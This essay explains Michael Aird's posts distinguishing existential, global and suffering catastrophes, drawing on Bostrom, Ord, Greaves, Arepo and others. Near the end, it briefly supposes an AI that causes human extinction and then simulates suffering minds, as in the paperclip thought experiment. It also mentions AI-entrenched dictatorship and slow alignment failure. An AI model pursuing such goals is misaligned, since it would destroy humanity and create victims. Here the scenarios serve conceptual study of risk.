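# Michael Aird on the difference between existential, global and suffering catastrophes

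## What were Aird's two posts about, and which definitions did they start from?

In 2020 the researcher Michael Aird published two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, that try to sort out the different uses of the term "existential risk". In the literature on large-scale risk, an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such an event. Human extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse of civilisation or a worldwide tyranny would also qualify if humanity could never recover from it. Writers often use "existential risk" in other ways. Some use it only for extinction, others for any global disaster, and others for the disaster itself rather than the risk of it.

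Aird's *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020), posted on 24 April, distinguishes existential risk from existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophic risk. He wrote it for the research organisation Convergence Analysis. He wrote the second post, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* (MichaelA, 2020), in his personal time and published it under that forum name on 15 July. It maps where the categories overlap and adds another, catastrophes of astronomical suffering.

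Aird accurately warns at the start of both posts that they mostly summarise and analyse existing ideas. The definitions and classifications come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Aird added the sorting, a small rewording of Ord's definition and a few labels. In a footnote to the Convergence Analysis post, he also explains that when he implies one meaning of a term is "correct", he means that it is useful or standard, or that it fits the explicit definitions. His claims are therefore about good usage, and can fairly be judged by whether that usage prevents mistakes.

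Aird later moved into AI governance. He was a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Ord also worked. He co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and became an associate director at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He is now AI Program Director at a philanthropic funder and leads its AI grantmaking, according to Longview Philanthropy's page *Michael Aird*.

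### Three definitions

Aird credits Bostrom with introducing the term in this sense. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). For example, a stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom defined them as those in which a bad outcome would either wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically reduce its potential for good. "Terminal" covers more than death here. Bostrom's examples for a single person include severe and permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison, so the concept included more than extinction from the start. Horrible events such as a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would count as endurable, and therefore not existential,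 because humanity could eventually recover.

The wording that most people quote comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which Aird dates to 2012, when the paper first circulated. Bostrom now defines an existential risk as one that threatens intelligent life from Earth with either "premature extinction" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes an end that comes after humanity has realised a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom counts a civilisation that flourishes until the heat death of the universe as an existential success. The word "desirable" specifies that the potential is for something good, so a rich and technically capable future may still be a failure.

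The definitions also differ on whether extinction has to be bad overall to count. In 2002 Bostrom held that humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist. The later paper counts every premature extinction, including any that some theories of value would rate as fairly benign.

Aird's posts take their working definitions from *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book on existential risk. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that destruction. Unlike Bostrom's definition, Ord's doesn't list extinction separately, but treats it as one of several ways to lose that potential. It also omits the word "permanent", presumably because potential that can be recovered was never destroyed. Ord defines both the catastrophe and the risk, while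 Bostrom defines only the risk.

These definitions depend heavily on the meaning of "potential". Aird observes that Bostrom never makes that meaning explicit. Ord understands potential in terms of all the futures that remain open to humanity, including those that depend on means nobody has yet invented, but he deliberately doesn't specify how that set of futures determines the amount of potential. He also leaves vague how much potential must be lost before the loss is existential, and Aird's rewording, "the vast majority", is meant to address this.

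The switch from "Earth-originating intelligent life" to "humanity" matters less than it might seem. Bostrom's 2013 paper uses "humanity" as shorthand for the longer phrase, and Ord sometimes writes "humanity (or our descendants)", as Aird noted in a follow-up post, *Are existential risks just about humanity* (2020).

### Ord's tree and Bostrom's four classes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use a story to show why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and its mass surveillance makes rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. On an extinction-only definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. But the worst of the damage came much earlier, when the regime made its control permanent, because after that something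 was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also finds the extinction-only definition too narrow. She says it misses, among other cases, extreme climate change that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support without making extinction come any sooner.

Ord classifies existential catastrophes by what gets locked in. The first type is extinction, a world without humans. The second, which Ord calls "failed continuation", is where humanity survives but loses its potential. Failed continuation divides into unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

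Dystopias divide again, according to how many of the people living in them want them:

- In an undesired dystopia nobody does. The EA Forum topic page on dystopia illustrates this with a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander. A society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the arrangement, and it lasts because no one can safely be the first to stop.
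- In an enforced dystopia some people want the system and the rest have to live under it. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard fictional case.
- In a desired dystopia most people want it. Ord's examples include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion, and one in which people replace themselves with machines that, unknown to them, cannot feel anything.

Bostrom's 2013 paper instead classifies existential catastrophes by technological maturity, which he defines as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. His categories only roughly match those in Ord's tree.

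| Bostrom's class | What happens | Nearest branch of Ord's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Extinction |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Unrecoverable collapse, for some cases |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unrecoverable dystopia |
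| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, which later developments ruin for good | Any of them |

Subsequent ruination has no branch of its own in Ord's scheme because Ord classifies catastrophes by the state humanity ends up in, whereas Bostrom also considers when things went wrong. The more interesting mismatch is stagnation, a class in which Bostrom includes collapse without recovery, an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding, and "plateauing", where progress levels off somewhere above the present level but far below maturity. Under Bostrom's scheme, a peaceful, fair and comfortable world that stayed at such a plateau for good would be an existential catastrophe by definition, because Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation by purely descriptive criteria and uses value judgements only for the other two classes. Under Ord's scheme, whether it was an existential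 catastrophe would depend on how much better things could have been. Ord accepts that merely locking in the current state would be an existential catastrophe, but only if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state.

Aird writes that whether a scenario counts as an existential catastrophe depends on one's moral theory, because the theory affects what counts as fulfilling or destroying humanity's potential. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it belongs on Ord's tree.

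### Why risk and catastrophe must stay apart

Bostrom titled his four-part list "Classes of Existential Risk". Aird remarks in a footnote that Bostrom must mean types of existential catastrophe. Aird is surely right, since extinction and stagnation are things that happen, and a risk is the chance of their happening. Nobody seems to dispute this distinction once it is stated. Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw it in their opening lines, and Greaves treats it as one of the few clear points in the area. Aird complains that in practice people use "existential risk" for both the catastrophe and the chance of it, and rarely use "existential catastrophe" at all.

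An existential risk can exist even when the catastrophe itself is impossible. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because the knowledge available at the time left some subjective probability of disaster. A risk in this sense can also shrink merely because someone does a better calculation.

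Aird illustrates the confusion with *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, in which Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) roughly estimated the danger from research on potentially pandemic pathogens. They started from an earlier estimate that accidents in American laboratories have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then quadrupled the result to cover research in other countries, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% per year. They then assumed that each such pandemic has a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk".

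The phrase is ambiguous, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) pointed out in an appendix to their review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, which first appeared in 2020. It might mean that one pandemic in ten thousand causes extinction, or that one in ten thousand carries a risk of extinction. (Aird's quotation of the remark has "one in ten pandemics" for the second reading, which looks like a slip.) Beard and colleagues reject the second reading as implausible, because any global pandemic surely carries some risk of extinction.

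The arithmetic supports the same reading. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiply the chance of a pandemic by one in ten thousand and treat the product, between 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁷, as the yearly probability of the final disaster. From this they calculate that a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems would cost between $31 and $1,600 per future life-year saved. On the second reading, the calculation would leave out the chance that a pandemic which carries the risk actually ends in extinction. If that chance were one in a hundred, the cost would rise a hundredfold, to between $3,100 and $160,000 per life-year, and the upper end would exceed the $100,000 that the paper gives as a usual limit for reasonable health spending in rich countries. A careful reader can work out the intended meaning, but someone who sees the sentence on its own, or copies the figure into a list of estimates,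 may miss it.

Aird does not mention another ambiguity in the same sentence. A figure in the paper loosely defines existential risk as the total extinction of humanity, but the one in ten thousand is supposed to include cases "where civilization permanently collapses". Even the more plausible of the two readings is therefore a little too narrow, because it covers only extinction.

The slip still appeared after Aird's post. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (2022) reports Ord as estimating "the probability of an existential risk" from a natural pandemic in the next hundred years at 0.01%, but Ord's figure is for an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, the paper's wording would make it almost certain that natural pandemics pose no existential risk at all.

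To avoid confusion with extinction, Aird follows Cotton-Barratt and Ord in suggesting that people who mean extinction say "extinction" or "extinction risk". They argue that "extinction risk" is clear to everyone, while "existential risk" is jargon. However, *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found that "existential risk" more often refers to the end of the species than to Bostrom's wider category. It quoted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, using the narrower definition on its own website. One reason for the narrower use is the word "existential" itself, since many of the cases it should cover are not obviously about the existence of anything. Greaves has some sympathy with the objection that the word fits these cases poorly, but keeps it for continuity with earlier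 discussions.

Not everyone who knows the definitions follows Aird's advice. A review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), gives Bostrom's full definition and notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and dystopian scenarios. The review then limits itself to existential risks that relate to extinction and treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable. Its readers know which risks it means because it states this restriction, so Aird's advice matters more for writers who don't state one.

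## How much must be lost, and how does unrecoverable collapse differ from extinction?

Ord counts nearly complete losses of humanity's potential as existential catastrophes, although his definition, read literally, might cover only its complete destruction. In a passage that Aird quotes in the Convergence Analysis post, Ord gives the example of a permanent collapse after which a few minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery, remain. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

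Aird would add this qualification to the definition, so that an existential catastrophe destroys "the vast majority" of humanity's long-term potential. The first commenter on the post liked the clarification but not the change to the definition, writing that Ord was presumably aiming for brevity and that his short definition works well enough without four more words. That is probably right for a popular book. The extra words are more useful to someone who has to classify a borderline case using only the one-line definition.

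If humanity loses some of its potential but not the vast majority, Aird calls the loss a "non-existential trajectory change". He groups it with existential catastrophes in a broader class of lasting changes to the course of the future, and adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

In 2021 Aird doubted that people's estimates would change much if losing "the vast majority" of potential meant losing 75% or 99% of it. Greaves also treats the figure as somewhat arbitrary, and suggests 90% while allowing that 50% would be reasonable. Aird's view is plausible only if few likely futures fall between the two thresholds. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption "Dichotomy" and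 argues against it. It argues, among other things, that groups with different values may divide the resources of space among themselves, and that only some may use their share well. If the groups that do so hold a fifth of the resources and the rest produce nothing of value, humanity falls 80% short of what it could have achieved. That is an existential catastrophe at the 75% threshold but not at the 99% threshold. If such futures are likely, the choice of threshold matters much more than Aird expected.

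### What "potential" leaves open

Aird thought it harder to say what potential is, and what it means to lose it, than to say how much of it must be lost. As he read it, Ord's definition makes potential depend on whatever moral theories we find credible, in proportion to how credible we find them. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether humanity would lose its potential by staying on Earth for ever, or by being replaced by strange but happy digital minds.

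In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) deny that such definitions are neutral in practice. They argue that the dominant approach to existential risk relies on total utilitarianism (the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being), transhumanism (there is value in moving beyond the present human form) and a strong priority for the far future. Few people hold all of these views. Ord, for example, treats a permanent collapse to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but Cremer and Kemp see no obvious reason why someone who chiefly values virtue, freedom or equality should agree.

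They also find Ord's plan circular. Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then work out, in a patient "Long Reflection", what its potential is. But without already having some view of that potential, nobody can tell which risks threaten it or whether they are now low. Cremer and Kemp accept that some cases are easy. An asteroid strike might remove so many plausibly good options that almost everyone would want to prevent it. The pace of technology is a harder case, since a transhumanist may fear slowing down while others fear speeding up.

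Aird's reading resolves only part of this problem. A definition can refer to the right moral theory without naming it, just as "the tallest person in the room" picks out somebody before anyone has been measured, but anyone who estimates the probability of existential catastrophe has to assume some theory. Two researchers who both arrive at 5% may therefore have estimated the chances of different events. For this reason, Cremer and Kemp see one advantage in Bostrom's open commitment to technological maturity, which is that a reader who disagrees can at least see what to reject. They recommend studying the causes of extinction and of global catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. This works best for extinction, because whether an event counts as extinction doesn't depend on anyone's values. However, Greaves points out that even people who don't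 think extinction would be very bad are likely to need a word for disasters such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

In the follow-up post for Convergence Analysis, Aird quotes Ord's explanation that the definition's focus on humanity does not exclude animals, the environment or our successors. The definition focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. So humanity's potential includes what it could do for other beings, and any new moral agents it creates count as part of humanity.

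Aird considers replacing humanity's potential with "the long-term potential for value in the universe", but rejects the idea. Another intelligent species might evolve on Earth after us, or might already exist elsewhere, and might achieve as much as we would have. If so, human extinction would destroy little of the universe's potential and, under the wider wording, might not count as an existential catastrophe. Aird accepts that keeping "humanity" has a different drawback, which is that an existential catastrophe might in theory not be very bad, because another species would achieve what we had failed to. He also prefers "humanity or its descendants" to Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life", because Bostrom's phrase would include any intelligent species that evolved on Earth after us.

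### From potential to expected value

Greaves tries to define "potential" precisely and concludes that we can do without the concept. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would destroy none of it, yet the dictatorship's takeover looks like a clear existential catastrophe. Nothing may ever become strictly impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. Ord also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best available course. Greaves objects that many feared scenarios, such as lasting dictatorship, are catastrophes exactly because humanity would not follow that course.

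Her solution is to weight the value of each possible future by its probability, which gives expected value. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of what humanity's future is worth in expectation. Immediate, painless extinction sets the scale. Let EV be the expected value as things stand, EV(C) the expected value if event C happens, and EV(X) the expected value if humanity goes extinct in that way. Leaving permanence aside, C qualifies when

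EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)]

where α is the large fraction. With α at 90%, and a future worth 100 units now and none after extinction, C must bring the expected value below 10 units.

Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes some strange cases. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all in torment, before the world returns to normal by 2200. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would not extend across the whole future.

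One could instead measure the loss by how much value the future actually turns out to lack. Greaves considers this reasonable, though it has awkward results. People living under a dictatorship could never be sure that its takeover was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might still fall. A trivial act, such as helping a stranger across the road, could also count as an existential catastrophe if it changed which people were later born and one of them became a permanent world tyrant a century afterwards.

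### Who survives, and what recovery means

Extinction leaves nobody alive, whereas after an unrecoverable collapse there are still people, possibly for a very long time, but they have no civilisation and no realistic way back to one. Aird, like Bostrom, counts only premature extinction, and in the MichaelA post he also excludes replacement by descendants we would welcome. Ord treats both extinction and unrecoverable collapse as ways of "getting locked into a bad set of futures".

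Another of Aird's posts for Convergence Analysis defines civilisational collapse as a drastic and lengthy fall in human population, or in political, economic and social complexity, across essentially the entire world. He adapted this from Jared Diamond, whose definition requires only "a considerable area". Neither definition depends on whether civilisation recovers, so a collapse is not in itself an existential catastrophe.

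The same post contains causal diagrams of how a dangerous technology might lead to an existential catastrophe. Researchers develop hazardous information, such as a method for making a pathogen. The information spreads, somebody uses it, a pandemic follows, civilisation collapses, and humanity never recovers. Some risks skip steps in this chain. A laboratory accident can start a pandemic before anyone has shared the method or deliberately used it. A large enough asteroid could lead directly to existential catastrophe, with no distinct period of collapse in between.

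The difference between collapse and extinction affects which precautions help. Seed banks might let the survivors of a collapse restart agriculture, but they would be useless after extinction. Refuges could keep enough people and institutions going to prevent a collapse, and could help survivors rebuild if one happens anyway. To decide how much to spend on seed banks, a funder needs to know how much of the risk of existential catastrophe involves collapse, not just the total risk.

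The word "unrecoverable" is harder to apply than the diagrams suggest. In a comment on Aird's post, the forum writer Arepo distinguished between humanity being unable to recover from a collapse and humanity not recovering in practice. Being unable to recover is much less probable because it suggests something much more specific, such as damage to so much of the Earth's surface that no global economy could ever develop again.

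Greaves's two ways of measuring loss can classify the same collapse differently. If survivors have a 90% chance of rebuilding but fail, the collapse was an existential catastrophe judged by the outcome, but not by the odds at the time. If they have a 1% chance and succeed, the reverse is true. Greaves can describe that unlikely recovery as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Cotton-Barratt and Ord's term for an event that raises expected value by a comparably large amount.

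Arepo took the objection further in 2022. If a collapse can be "unrecoverable" and still leave a remote chance of recovery, the word must mean "unlikely to recover", and likelihood comes in degrees. Even the 2008 financial crisis might have raised the risk of premature extinction slightly. On sufficiently pessimistic assumptions, humanity may already be in an unrecoverable state. Arepo also doubted that collapse and extinction are very different in the long run. People confined to Earth by a collapse would die out far sooner than a civilisation that had spread to other stars, so most of the lost value would come from that early extinction rather than the hardship before it.

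Arepo also objects to the word "existential", because a civilisation could last until the end of the universe and still count as an existential catastrophe if it had much less welfare than it might have had. Arepo would rather ask separately how many people will live and how well. The complaint about the name is fair, but the argument about early extinction assumes that most of the value at stake lies in very large numbers of future lives. Someone who rejects that assumption has more reason to distinguish collapse from extinction.

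In *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, Arepo (2025) tries to calculate how much would be lost in a collapse even if humanity recovered. Arepo defines recovery as regaining technology up to the point where a civilisation could again cause its own collapse, and success as getting past that dangerous period and settling other star systems for most of the time the universe remains habitable. Each civilisation uses up the most accessible fuels and ores, so its successor develops more slowly and spends longer in danger.

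In one of the essay's scenarios, the dangerous period began in 1945 and lasts 120 years, with a 0.1% chance of collapse each year. Our civilisation has about 40 years of that period left, and its chance of getting through is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%. If scarcity makes progress 16 times slower, the next civilisation needs 1,920 years, and its chance is 0.999¹⁹²⁰, or 15%. A collapse would then be about 84% as bad as extinction, even if recovery were certain. If progress is only four times slower, the next civilisation's chance is 62%.

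These inputs are Arepo's guesses, and the result is extremely sensitive to the slowdown, for which there is no good estimate. Luisa Rodriguez and Carl Shulman have suggested informally that future civilisations might have it as easy as we did, because we have left so many refined materials behind. Arepo expects this to help only a little, partly because much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years. Whatever the right figure, a civilisation that rebuilds industry must still survive what comes afterwards. Arepo's earlier *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* therefore examines how likely humanity is to reach the end state it wants, possibly after several collapses and recoveries. Arepo writes that in this sense "nothing and everything is an existential risk", because some chance always remains, so no single collapse strictly destroys humanity's potential, but a series of them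 could reduce the odds almost to zero.

### Comparing losses without a threshold

Arepo's remedy is to compare expected losses instead of sorting events into categories. The following figures are illustrative and assume that unrecoverable collapse destroys all of humanity's potential.

| Risk | Chance | Average share of potential lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1% | 100% | 1% |
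| Collapse with 95% odds of full recovery | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Permanent loss of 30% of potential | 10% | 30% | 3% |

The permanent 30% reduction has the largest expected loss, but it is not existential under Aird's wording, so someone who looked only at existential risks would leave it out.

*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a case in which such an omission leads to the wrong decision. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%, through more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with subscript 0 for the situation without the government and 1 for the situation with it. The change in expected value is

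(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The article calls the term before the plus sign "existential impact" and the term after it "trajectory impact". If K₀ is 1 and an existential catastrophe is worth 0, the world government has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. Overall it makes the future worse by 0.04, although someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would favour it.

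None of this makes Aird's categories wrong. He named the 30% loss and warned against dismissing it. The mistake is to treat "existential" as a ranking. Expected value doesn't avoid the moral disagreement about potential either. Cremer and Kemp criticise the expected-value definition along with others, and people with different values will find it much harder to agree that a future has lost 30% of its value than that everyone has died.

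### Slow and unnoticed catastrophes

Aird argues in the Convergence Analysis post that an existential catastrophe need not be sudden or visibly destructive, even though the word "catastrophe" suggests something like a nuclear war, because the definition concerns only the loss of potential. Ord gives the example of climate change. If people alive now made a distant climate disaster all but inevitable, the existential catastrophe would happen now, when humanity loses its potential, rather than when the worst effects arrive. Ord's estimates of risk over the next hundred years therefore include disasters whose point of no return falls within that period, even if the damage comes later.

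An existential catastrophe may also cause no visible damage, as when humanity locks in the present state of the world by irrevocably giving up further technological progress. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at once, but may have lost most of what its life could have been. Aird thinks a slow failure of AI alignment described by the researcher Paul Christiano would also qualify. But his causal diagrams were meant for fast catastrophes, and he says they are not intended to capture slow ones.

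An unnoticed catastrophe complicates the use of expected value, because people's estimates may stay high after their prospects are gone. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only the regime's inner circle knows this. Everyone else still reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they learned the truth, their estimate of the future would fall sharply, and a definition based on how evidence changes estimates would count the discovery as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what an event would bring about, which makes the takeover the catastrophe because the discovery does nothing to make the regime permanent.

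A gradual loss may have no such moment. If each of a hundred successive changes removed 3% of the remaining expected value, about 95% would be gone by the end, yet no single change would come near a 90% threshold. One can treat the whole process as the event. Greaves also discusses a definition that suits this case, under which an existential catastrophe occurred between two dates if expected value, based on the objective chances of good and bad futures at each date, fell far enough. She leans towards a different definition.

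## How do existential, global and suffering catastrophes overlap?

Aird's second post presents three Venn diagrams. The first contains only existential catastrophes, divided into extinction and failed continuation. The second adds a circle for global catastrophes, such as pandemics and world wars, and the third adds one for catastrophes of astronomical suffering. Aird did not size the regions by likelihood. His main claim is that no circle in the last diagram lies wholly inside another.

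### How bad is "global"?

Aird's definition of a global catastrophe comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). They use "global catastrophic risk" loosely, for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. An earthquake that caused 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too small to count. A flu pandemic that caused 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses would count, even if some region escaped it. They leave the range in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book in *Risk Analysis*, gives the upper figures as the minimum, but an event that killed a million people might well qualify under the book's wording.

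By these figures, there have been many global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic's examples include the An Shi Rebellion in eighth-century China, the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars. As far as anyone can tell, none of these destroyed humanity's long-term potential, so they were global but not existential catastrophes. Aird infers that global catastrophes may be much more likely than existential ones.

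Arepo applies the thresholds to Covid. By Arepo's figures, the pandemic had caused about 6 million confirmed deaths by 2022, probably over 20 million in total, and more than $10 trillion in losses. It therefore clearly qualifies as a global catastrophe, but Arepo was unsure whether people who work on the long-term future treat it as one. Many of them seem to have a higher threshold in mind. Aird (2020), in *Collection of some definitions of global catastrophic risks (GCRs)*, found one definition that requires the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 750 million people, and knew of people who would set the threshold at 100 million deaths.

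Arepo also objects to fixed dollar amounts, because the world economy had grown about 2.5-fold in twenty years. A $10 trillion loss in 2000 would have been 2.5 times as large relative to the economy as the same loss two decades later. After a century of growth at that rate, the economy would be almost 100 times larger, and the same loss would be tiny by comparison. The definition also sets no time limit, although many historical disasters lasted for years or decades. A proportional threshold with a deadline avoids both problems. One forecasting question in Aird's collection uses a fall in population of at least 10% within five years, but neither world war would meet that threshold.

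Arepo's broader worry is that the category encourages people to assume that disasters with more deaths do more damage to the long-term future. This is easy to believe of extinction, but it is less obvious that an event that kills 10 million people does more lasting harm than one that kills 10,000. Arepo wants an argument for the assumption before people adopt terms that rely on it.

### Can an existential catastrophe fail to be global?

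Aird thinks an existential catastrophe could occur without being a global catastrophe. Extinction would be global, and an unrecoverable collapse would involve major economic damage almost by definition. But a desired dystopia, which most of its inhabitants want, might begin without any sudden rise in deaths or economic losses, and they might never recognise it as a catastrophe. Some undesired or enforced dystopias, such as totalitarian regimes, might also arise with little bloodshed. An existential catastrophe could still lead to deaths later, for example by preventing the invention of a life-saving technology. Aird would not call it global for that reason alone, though he considers the point debatable and fairly unimportant.

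Bostrom and Cirkovic, whose book Aird relies on, disagree with him. They call existential risks a subset of global catastrophic risks and include "worldwide tyrannies" among possible global catastrophes. In their book, as in Bostrom's 2002 scheme, "terminal" harm need not involve any deaths. Aird in effect treats their figures for deaths and dollars as the definition of a global catastrophe, but they give the figures to indicate how large the damage must be. By their wording, a permanent and miserable world dictatorship would be a global catastrophe even if it took power without bloodshed, which also seems the more natural usage.

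Aird's case is stronger for desired dystopias. A contented society might keep vast numbers of suffering digital minds without realising that they can suffer. Its human members may be better off than anyone alive today. This society seems to fall outside the book's loose definition, which mentions only human well-being, but the book's claim about subsets would put it inside. The book doesn't resolve this conflict, and its measure of a risk's scope adds to the uncertainty by including "other morally relevant beings".

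Other definitions give different answers. Aird quotes one by Yassif, apparently written for the funder Open Philanthropy, which defines a global catastrophic risk as something that could permanently change civilisation's course in a way that undermines its long-term potential or threatens its survival. Under this definition, every existential catastrophe would also be a global one, even if nobody noticed it. Many familiar disasters would not qualify, such as a pandemic that killed tens of millions but after which humanity's prospects fully recovered. The only global catastrophes that were not existential would be lasting but partial losses, which Aird calls non-existential trajectory changes.

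Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that some people who work professionally on existential risk use "global catastrophic risk" for events that kill a substantial fraction of humanity without causing extinction, and "existential risk" mainly for events that do cause it. Under this usage, the two categories hardly overlap. A claim such as "most global catastrophic risks are not existential" may therefore be true by definition under this usage but doubtful under another.

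### What counts as an s-risk?

The third diagram covers suffering risks, or s-risks. Daniel (2017) defined an s-risk as the risk of an outcome involving "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", far more than in all of Earth's history. The definition comes from *S-risks*, a talk for what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that focuses on these risks. Daniel built on Bostrom's classification of risks by scope and severity, which Bostrom and Cirkovic had already suggested extending to "cosmic" scope and to "hellish" states worse than death. S-risks in Daniel's sense are extreme in both scope and severity.

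Writers sometimes use "s-risk" for both an event and the risk of it. Aird therefore proposed calling the event a "suffering catastrophe", a phrase he had not seen before, by analogy with "existential catastrophe".

The Center has since redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to expected future suffering. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at the Center, gave two reasons for the change in a 2022 comment on Aird's post. The older definition could apply to a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally have headaches, and calling that future an s-risk might wrongly suggest that the whole of it ought to be prevented. The older definition could also make s-risks in general look unimportant, by including cases that even people strongly focused on suffering would not prioritize. Aird agreed that the newer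 definition seemed better and added it to his post after the old one.

The headache example is a valid objection to the wording Aird quotes, which refers only to "suffering on an astronomical scale". But Daniel's talk specified "severe" suffering, which arguably already excluded headaches.

The newer definition has its own drawback, because whether an event qualifies depends on how much other suffering we expect. If we expect 1,000 units of future suffering, an event that adds 500 is clearly significant. But if terrible futures become more likely and the expected total rises to a million, the same event adds only 0.05% and may no longer count, although it is just as bad for its victims.

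Researchers still use more than one definition. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the newer one. In 2026 the Center's agenda on the personas of AI models, listed on its *Research* page, described s-risks as "the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI". This is a brief statement of the Center's mission, so it probably isn't meant to replace the newer definition. Read literally, though, it would exclude suffering that AI did not cause, such as the suffering of wild animals that human settlers took to other planets.

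### The two mistakes, and the regions of the diagram

Aird says that people sometimes discuss s-risks as if they were entirely separate from existential risks, and sometimes as if they were a subset of them. The first mistake is easy to make if one equates existential risk with extinction risk, as Daniel had seen people do, because many of the worst s-risks involve a surviving civilisation. For example, a stable world tyranny might keep billions of people in each generation in slavery-like conditions, which would both destroy humanity's potential and cause suffering on an enormous scale.

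The second mistake comes from respectable sources. In the subtitle of his talk, Daniel calls s-risks "the worst existential risks". In their Alignment Forum wiki entry, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish treat them as an example of existential risk under Bostrom's original definition. But in a passage updated in 2019, Daniel acknowledges that some s-risks may not be existential, because fulfilling humanity's potential might itself involve astronomical suffering.

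A Venn diagram of the three types of catastrophe has seven regions, and the table gives an example for each. Five examples come from Aird's post and the works he draws on. The other two are added here as illustrations.

| Region | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | The Spanish flu | Bostrom and Cirkovic |
| Existential only | People willingly replace themselves with machines that, unknown to them, cannot feel | Ord |
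| Suffering only | A universe one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, if that is the best humanity could achieve | Daniel |
| Global and existential | An asteroid kills everyone | Illustration |
| Global and suffering | A war kills 50 million people and leaves trillions of digital minds in torment for a century, after which a good future resumes | Illustration |
| Existential and suffering | A desired dystopia spreads suffering wild animals to other planets | MichaelA |
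| All three | AI causes human extinction, then runs simulations that contain suffering minds | MichaelA |

The AI in the last example need not be cruel. Daniel uses the thought experiment of a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might simulate sentient beings to study paperclip production or to estimate whether aliens are likely to interfere. It might also create "worker" programs that learn through something like pain. More harm would then follow extinction, and an estimate of the probability of extinction would not distinguish this future from one in which the universe stayed empty.

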